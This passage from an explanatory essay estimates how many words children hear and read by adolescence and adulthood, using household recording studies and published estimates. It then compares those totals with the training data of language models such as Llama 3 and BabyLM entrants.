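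The eight children had between 495 and 990 days of recording. The child with 27 million words therefore heard at least 27,000 a day during recorded hours, and the child with 6 million heard between 6,000 and 12,000. LENA's averages for Denver and London, about 12,700 and 17,800, fall between these two children's figures. Most other estimates do too, because the higher figure is more than twice the lower. Eight families are too few to show where in this range a typical child falls.

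The great advantage of these totals is that they are counts from recordings of most of the days in question, whereas Hart and Risley had to extrapolate years from 31 hours per child. The Princeton team's hourly rates need more care, because Raviv and colleagues measured them only in 20-minute stretches of continuous speech. These rates range from 2,670 to 3,806 words an hour, with a median of about 3,520. Multiplying the median by a 14-hour waking day would give 49,000 words, nearly twice the recorded daily figure for the child with the most words.

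The totals undercount what the children heard because the recordings have gaps. The devices covered two to five rooms per home. Cameras went off after dinner, so bedtime stories and talk during the night are missing. Families could pause the system at any time, and recording often stopped when they traveled. Anything said in the car, at daycare or at a grandparent's house is also missing.

Selecting the speech near the infant introduces an error in the other direction. People checked 100 random minutes from each of the eight homes. The software had found 90% of the minutes with both the infant and speech, but 24% of the minutes it selected lacked one or both, so it selected about 18% more minutes than it should have. If the wrong minutes had as much talk as the right ones, the word totals would be too high by the same percentage. The companion paper describes selecting speech near "a child",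 so the published totals may also include minutes when an older sibling was in the room but the infant was not. The transcripts cover all speech detected nearby, which can include television and the child's own words.

Transcription is the least certain step. Raviv and colleagues compared WhisperX with human transcripts of 366 half-minute segments. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the human transcript, was 51%. When two people transcribed the same audio, the rate between their transcripts was 49%. Much of the speech was faint or overlapping, and listeners disagreed about what to write down at all.

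A word total can be accurate even if many of the transcribed words are wrong. WhisperX's word counts correlated with the human counts at 0.84, but that doesn't show whether they were too high or too low on average. The program reproduced 59% of the words in the human transcripts, and 74% of the words it wrote were correct by the same standard. These figures imply that it wrote about 20% fewer words than the people did, which would roughly offset the extra minutes. But the comparison between two people shows a similar shortfall, so the 20% may come partly from how the researchers calculated the averages. An uncertainty of about 20% in either direction seems reasonable for these totals, before allowing for the unrecorded hours.

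The Princeton researchers' main argument for recording so much is that small samples miss what is particular to each home. They compared how often each word occurred in the eight homes and in CHILDES, a large shared archive of shorter recordings from many families. About half of the words had a similar frequency (within a factor of two) in no more than four of the nine collections. They then drew random days from a single home and checked what share of words had roughly the right frequency. The share rose only slowly as they added days, because most words are rare and may not come up for weeks.

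They found a related effect when they trained a speech model on one child's recordings, turned into clean synthetic speech. With all the speech, the model learned nearly all of a standard list of 649 early words by the equivalent of 24 months. With 30% of each day's speech it learned 80 of them, and with 10% it learned none. This doesn't show how much speech a child needs, because the researchers had tuned the model to match that child's progress, and it had to go over a day's worth of speech some 25 to 30 times.

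Counting word tokens requires much less recording. Common words make up most of any conversation, so missing the week when a family talked about kangaroos hardly changes the total. Ten well-chosen days capture about 90% of the lasting differences between families in how much adults talk, according to the formula applied earlier to the London recordings. Recording for a thousand days is worthwhile for learning which words a child hears, but a few representative days from many more families would be more useful for estimating the total number.

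## From daily counts to totals by adolescence and adulthood

Hart and Risley stopped observing each child at the child's third birthday, and the children in LENA's Denver sample were no older than four. To estimate how many words a person has heard by 13 or 20, writers take a rate from early childhood and assume it continues.

Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that the speech around a child amounts to between 100,000 and one million words a month. The lower rate adds up to 6 million words by age five and 24 million by age 20, though Frank gives the second figure as 30 million. The higher rate adds up to 60 million and 240 million by the same ages. For a 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for many years, he raises the upper bound to about 400 million.

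### Where the two rates come from

For the lower rate, Frank cites the study of 61 North American homes by Bergelson and colleagues, but the rate cannot come from their results. They measured speech in minutes, not words, and only in the talkative parts of the day. At 150 words a minute, their figure for child-directed speech would come to about 620,000 words a month for a 12-hour day. That is an overestimate, but it is six times the rate Frank cites them for. He may have taken the rate from one of the earlier studies listed in the paper's supplement. On his blog, Babies Learning Language (2023), he qualified the rate with "maybe" and applied it to children in poor homes who hear limited speech addressed to them.

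The lower rate, 100,000 words a month, comes to about 275 words an hour over a 12-hour day, the same as the lowest average for any low-income group in Dailey and Bergelson's review. Cristia (2020), in *Language input and outcome variation as a test of theory plausibility*, estimates that by age three children have heard 5 million words of child-directed speech in the cultures where they hear least and 30 million where they hear most. Five million by age three is about 140,000 a month. So 100,000 a month is a reasonable low figure for speech addressed to a child, but probably too low for all the speech the child hears.

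The higher rate has better support. Roy and colleagues transcribed about 530,000 words a month from one boy's home. They recorded roughly 70% of his waking hours and transcribed nearly 90% of those recordings. Adjusting for the unrecorded hours and untranscribed recordings gives about 850,000 words a month, including words the boy said himself.

Frank's other source for the higher rate is Dupoux's *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (2016), which converts the results of four earlier studies into words per year. The group averages for all speech run from 3.3 million words a year in low-income American families to 18.2 million in six well-off ones. Individual families range from 460,000 to 25.7 million. One million words a month, or 12 million a year, therefore describes a talkative household, and some children hear more.

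Dupoux warns that these conversions should be taken with "a large grain of salt". Under his assumptions, the child who heard 25.7 million words a year would have heard speech during 87% of a nine-hour waking day. His average for Hart and Risley's professional families, 11.0 million, is almost the same as their 11.2 million, but only by coincidence. They multiplied the hourly rate by a 14-hour day, while he multiplied it by nine hours and then added 56% for overheard speech.

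### Totals at 13 and 20

The table multiplies five yearly rates by 13 and 20 years. The columns with reading add 13 million words a year from age five.

| Source of the rate | Million words of speech a year | Speech by 13 (millions) | Speech by 20 (millions) | With reading, by 13 (millions) | With reading, by 20 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, low | 1.2 | 16 | 24 | 120 | 219 |
| Hart and Risley, welfare families | 3.2 | 42 | 64 | 146 | 259 |
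| LENA, Denver average | 4.64 | 60 | 93 | 164 | 288 |
| Hart and Risley, professional families | 11.2 | 146 | 224 | 250 | 419 |
| Frank, high | 12 | 156 | 240 | 260 | 435 |

The Denver row is the best guide to an average American child because it comes from day-long recordings of 329 families. Its totals count the 12-hour recording as the full day. A 14-hour day at the same hourly rate would raise them to 70 million words by age 13 and 108 million by age 20.

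Estimates by other writers mostly fall within the table's range. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. The website Educating Silicon gives 100 to 200 million by age 20, including reading, and explicitly assumes that childhood rates persist. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million for the average college-aged person, about what the Denver rate would give with even heavier reading than the table assumes.

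### How much reading adds

The figure of 13 million words a year comes from the code Frank posted for his graph, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (2024). The code assumes 250,000 words a week, or two and a half books of 100,000 words each. Over 15 years this adds 195 million words, twice as many as the Denver child hears in 20 years.

Very few children read that much. It comes to 35,600 words a day, which would take about two and a half hours at an adult's speed of 240 words a minute and 11 hours at 53 words a minute, a typical speed at the end of first grade. Frank was setting an upper bound, so the assumption is acceptable there, but that much reading should not be added to an estimate for an average child.

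More ordinary reading habits add far fewer words. A child who reads for 15 minutes a day from age five to 13, with reading speed rising from zero to 150 words a minute, reads only about 5 million words. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) cites an estimate by the psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais of 3,500 words a day, or 25 million by age 20. Educating Silicon assumes that an avid reader reads a book a week, or about 5 million words a year, which would add 75 million between five and 20. All of these figures depend on assumed reading habits, and the largest total by age 20 is eight times the smallest. With Landauer and Dumais's estimate included, the Denver child's total would reach about 118 million words by age 20.

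### Speech after age four

The weakest assumption in the table is that children keep hearing speech at the same rate after age four. LENA's counts were nearly flat across the first four years, but then children start school, where they spend hours with a teacher and classmates. Teenagers may spend more time with friends, or alone with a phone. *The everyday speech environments of preschoolers with and without cochlear implants* reports that adult speech is spread more evenly over the day for older children. That measure doesn't depend on the amount of speech, so it doesn't show whether the total rises or falls.

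Counts of the words adults speak provide a rough check. *Learning and change in a dual lexicon model of speech production* cites voice recordings in which college-aged adults spoke about 16,000 words a day. If every word had one listener, people would on average hear as many words as they speak, or 5.8 million a year. With two listeners per word, they would hear 11.7 million. Both figures lie between the Denver rate and Frank's high rate.

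If a Denver child began hearing 5.8 million words a year at age five, the total by age 20 would be 111 million instead of 93 million, about a fifth more. So conversation alone is unlikely to raise the total tenfold. This check is crude, since students may talk more or less than other people, and lectures and broadcasts reach far more than two listeners.

### Could anyone reach a billion by adulthood?

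A larger figure, one billion words, also circulates. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "Humans hear a billion words in a lifetime," according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener*.

A billion words is a high but possible figure for a lifetime. Over 80 years, it works out to 12.5 million a year, or 34,000 a day, close to Frank's upper rate for speech. The Denver rate gives about 370 million over the same period.

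A billion words is too high an estimate for the total by early adulthood. Reaching it by age 20 takes 50 million words a year, or 137,000 a day. Over 16 waking hours, that is 143 words a minute, so a person would have to hear someone talking at an ordinary pace, without a pause, all day, every day from birth. At Frank's high rate for speech plus heavy reading, a person reaches a billion at about age 42 or 43.

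The best case for a billion by age 20 adds media and school:

| Source | Assumption | Million words by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Frank's high rate from birth | 240 |
| Reading | 13 million words a year from age five | 195 |
| Television | Five hours a day from age five, at 143 words a minute | 235 |
| School | Talk at 150 words a minute for half of a six-hour day, 180 days a year from age five | 73 |
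| Total | | 743 |

Even this total falls a quarter short of a billion, and it counts many hours twice. Reading, television and school would take up 13 and a half hours of a school day, leaving little time for another 33,000 words of conversation. The sum passes a billion only if the speech row uses the most talkative family in Dupoux's table, whose rate would give 514 million words by age 20. A heavy reader or a child with the television always on could plausibly reach several hundred million. A billion by age 20 is far more than the recordings support for an ordinary child.

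### Comparison with language models

Developers measure a language model's training text in tokens. Unlike the word tokens counted so far, these may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A common conversion for English is 0.75 words per token, or about 1.3 tokens per word, but the ratio depends on the text and the software. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), 24 million words of transcribed family conversation became about 47 million tokens.

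Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but Meta has published a figure. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Bigger is not always better* that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. That is roughly 190,000 times what the average Denver child hears by 13, and 26,000 times the total for a 20-year-old at Frank's upper bound with reading included. Frank's own comparison, which used older and smaller training sets, gave a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

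The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text that a child might encounter, also used such estimates to set its limits. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, taken from LENA's Denver study. At those rates, a child would hear 24 to 84 million words over 12 years, which the organizers rounded up to 100 million. A smaller track allows 10 million words, which a child would hear in about one and a half to five years.

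The range of 2 to 7 million words a year covers about nine in ten of the Denver families, if their averages follow a bell curve. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) uses the same range to estimate that children hear 26 to 91 million words by age 13. Wilcox and colleagues cite the same study for a total under 100 million at the start of adolescence. A bias in LENA's Denver counts would affect all of these papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

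Wilcox and colleagues report that the best models in the first BabyLM Challenge came within a few percentage points of human performance on tests of whether a sentence is grammatical. But the models' training text differed from what a child hears. Only about 40% of it came from sources intended or suitable for children, and some of that was books and simplified English.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead used transcripts of videos recorded from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking families, with children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained small language models on each family's transcripts separately, on mixtures of families, and on all 20 together. In one test, the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. Models trained on one family averaged 55% to 58%, depending on their design and size, and those trained on all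 the families scored 63% to 67%.

The models did much worse on two tests of meaning and everyday knowledge, where even those trained on all the families scored near 50%. When the researchers trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of artificial conversations between children and caregivers, written by GPT-4, scores rose on every test as the amount of data grew. Feng and colleagues suggest that the artificial conversations may have been richer and more varied than the real ones.

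Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families also differed by several points in their scores. The datasets that led to higher scores tended to have more predictable word pairs and more varied sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, among other features. This fits the idea that the kind of speech matters as well as the amount. But the models did no better than word frequency at predicting when children learned particular words.

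The failures on meaning are weak evidence of what a model could learn from a whole childhood of speech. The average family supplied 142,000 tokens, which is what the Denver child hears in 11 days if a token is roughly a word. All 20 families together supplied 2.8 million tokens, or what that child hears in about seven months.

### Why the ratio does not measure efficiency

Llama 3's developers may have used far more text than any particular skill required, so the difference in word counts doesn't show that a child learns 190,000 times more efficiently. The BabyLM results show that a model can learn much of English grammar from 100 million words. Much of Llama 3's training text also supports abilities that no 13-year-old has, since it covers dozens of languages, and 17% of it is computer code, according to Wilcox and colleagues.

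Children may also hear more speech than they need. Dupoux points out that some children can hear ten times as much speech as others, yet nearly all start babbling between 6 and 10 months. If the time they took to start babbling depended proportionally on how many words they heard, some would start at 6 months and others at 5 years. Vocabulary depends more on input than babbling does, so the minimum amount of speech needed probably differs between skills.

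Children also learn from more than words. Frank lists sight, touch and the other senses, conversations the child takes part in, and whatever evolution has built into the brain. Gert Westermann, a psychologist quoted in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, emphasizes that children play an active role in their learning.

Counting the other senses can reverse the ratio. *data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts a person's sensory input into about 31,700 trillion tokens by age 30, some 2,000 times Llama 3's training set. A commenter objected that most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve. There is no agreed way to convert sight into words, so this ratio measures efficiency no better than the first.

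Efficiency may also change as a child grows. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* finds that children's returns from additional input increase, while those of language models do not. To estimate how often children hear a word before they learn it, the researchers multiply the number of words heard per month, the age in months at which children learn the word, and the word's share of all speech. If a word makes up one in every 10,000 words and children learn it at 24 months, they would have heard it about 930 times at the Denver rate, and 240 or 2,400 times at Frank's two rates. The tenfold uncertainty in how much speech children hear therefore creates a tenfold uncertainty in any estimate of how efficiently they learn words.

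Even a perfect word count would not tell us how to compare what children and language models have learned. Frank notes that researchers often give models complex reasoning problems, while they give children simple tasks with plenty of help. It would be fairer to train a model on about as much language as a child hears and give both the same test. Wilcox and colleagues argue that such a model can also help settle whether children need inborn knowledge of grammar. If it learns a rule without any built-in grammar, the rule is learnable from that amount of text. A model trained on thousands of times more sentences cannot show this, because its training data may include examples that a child would never hear.
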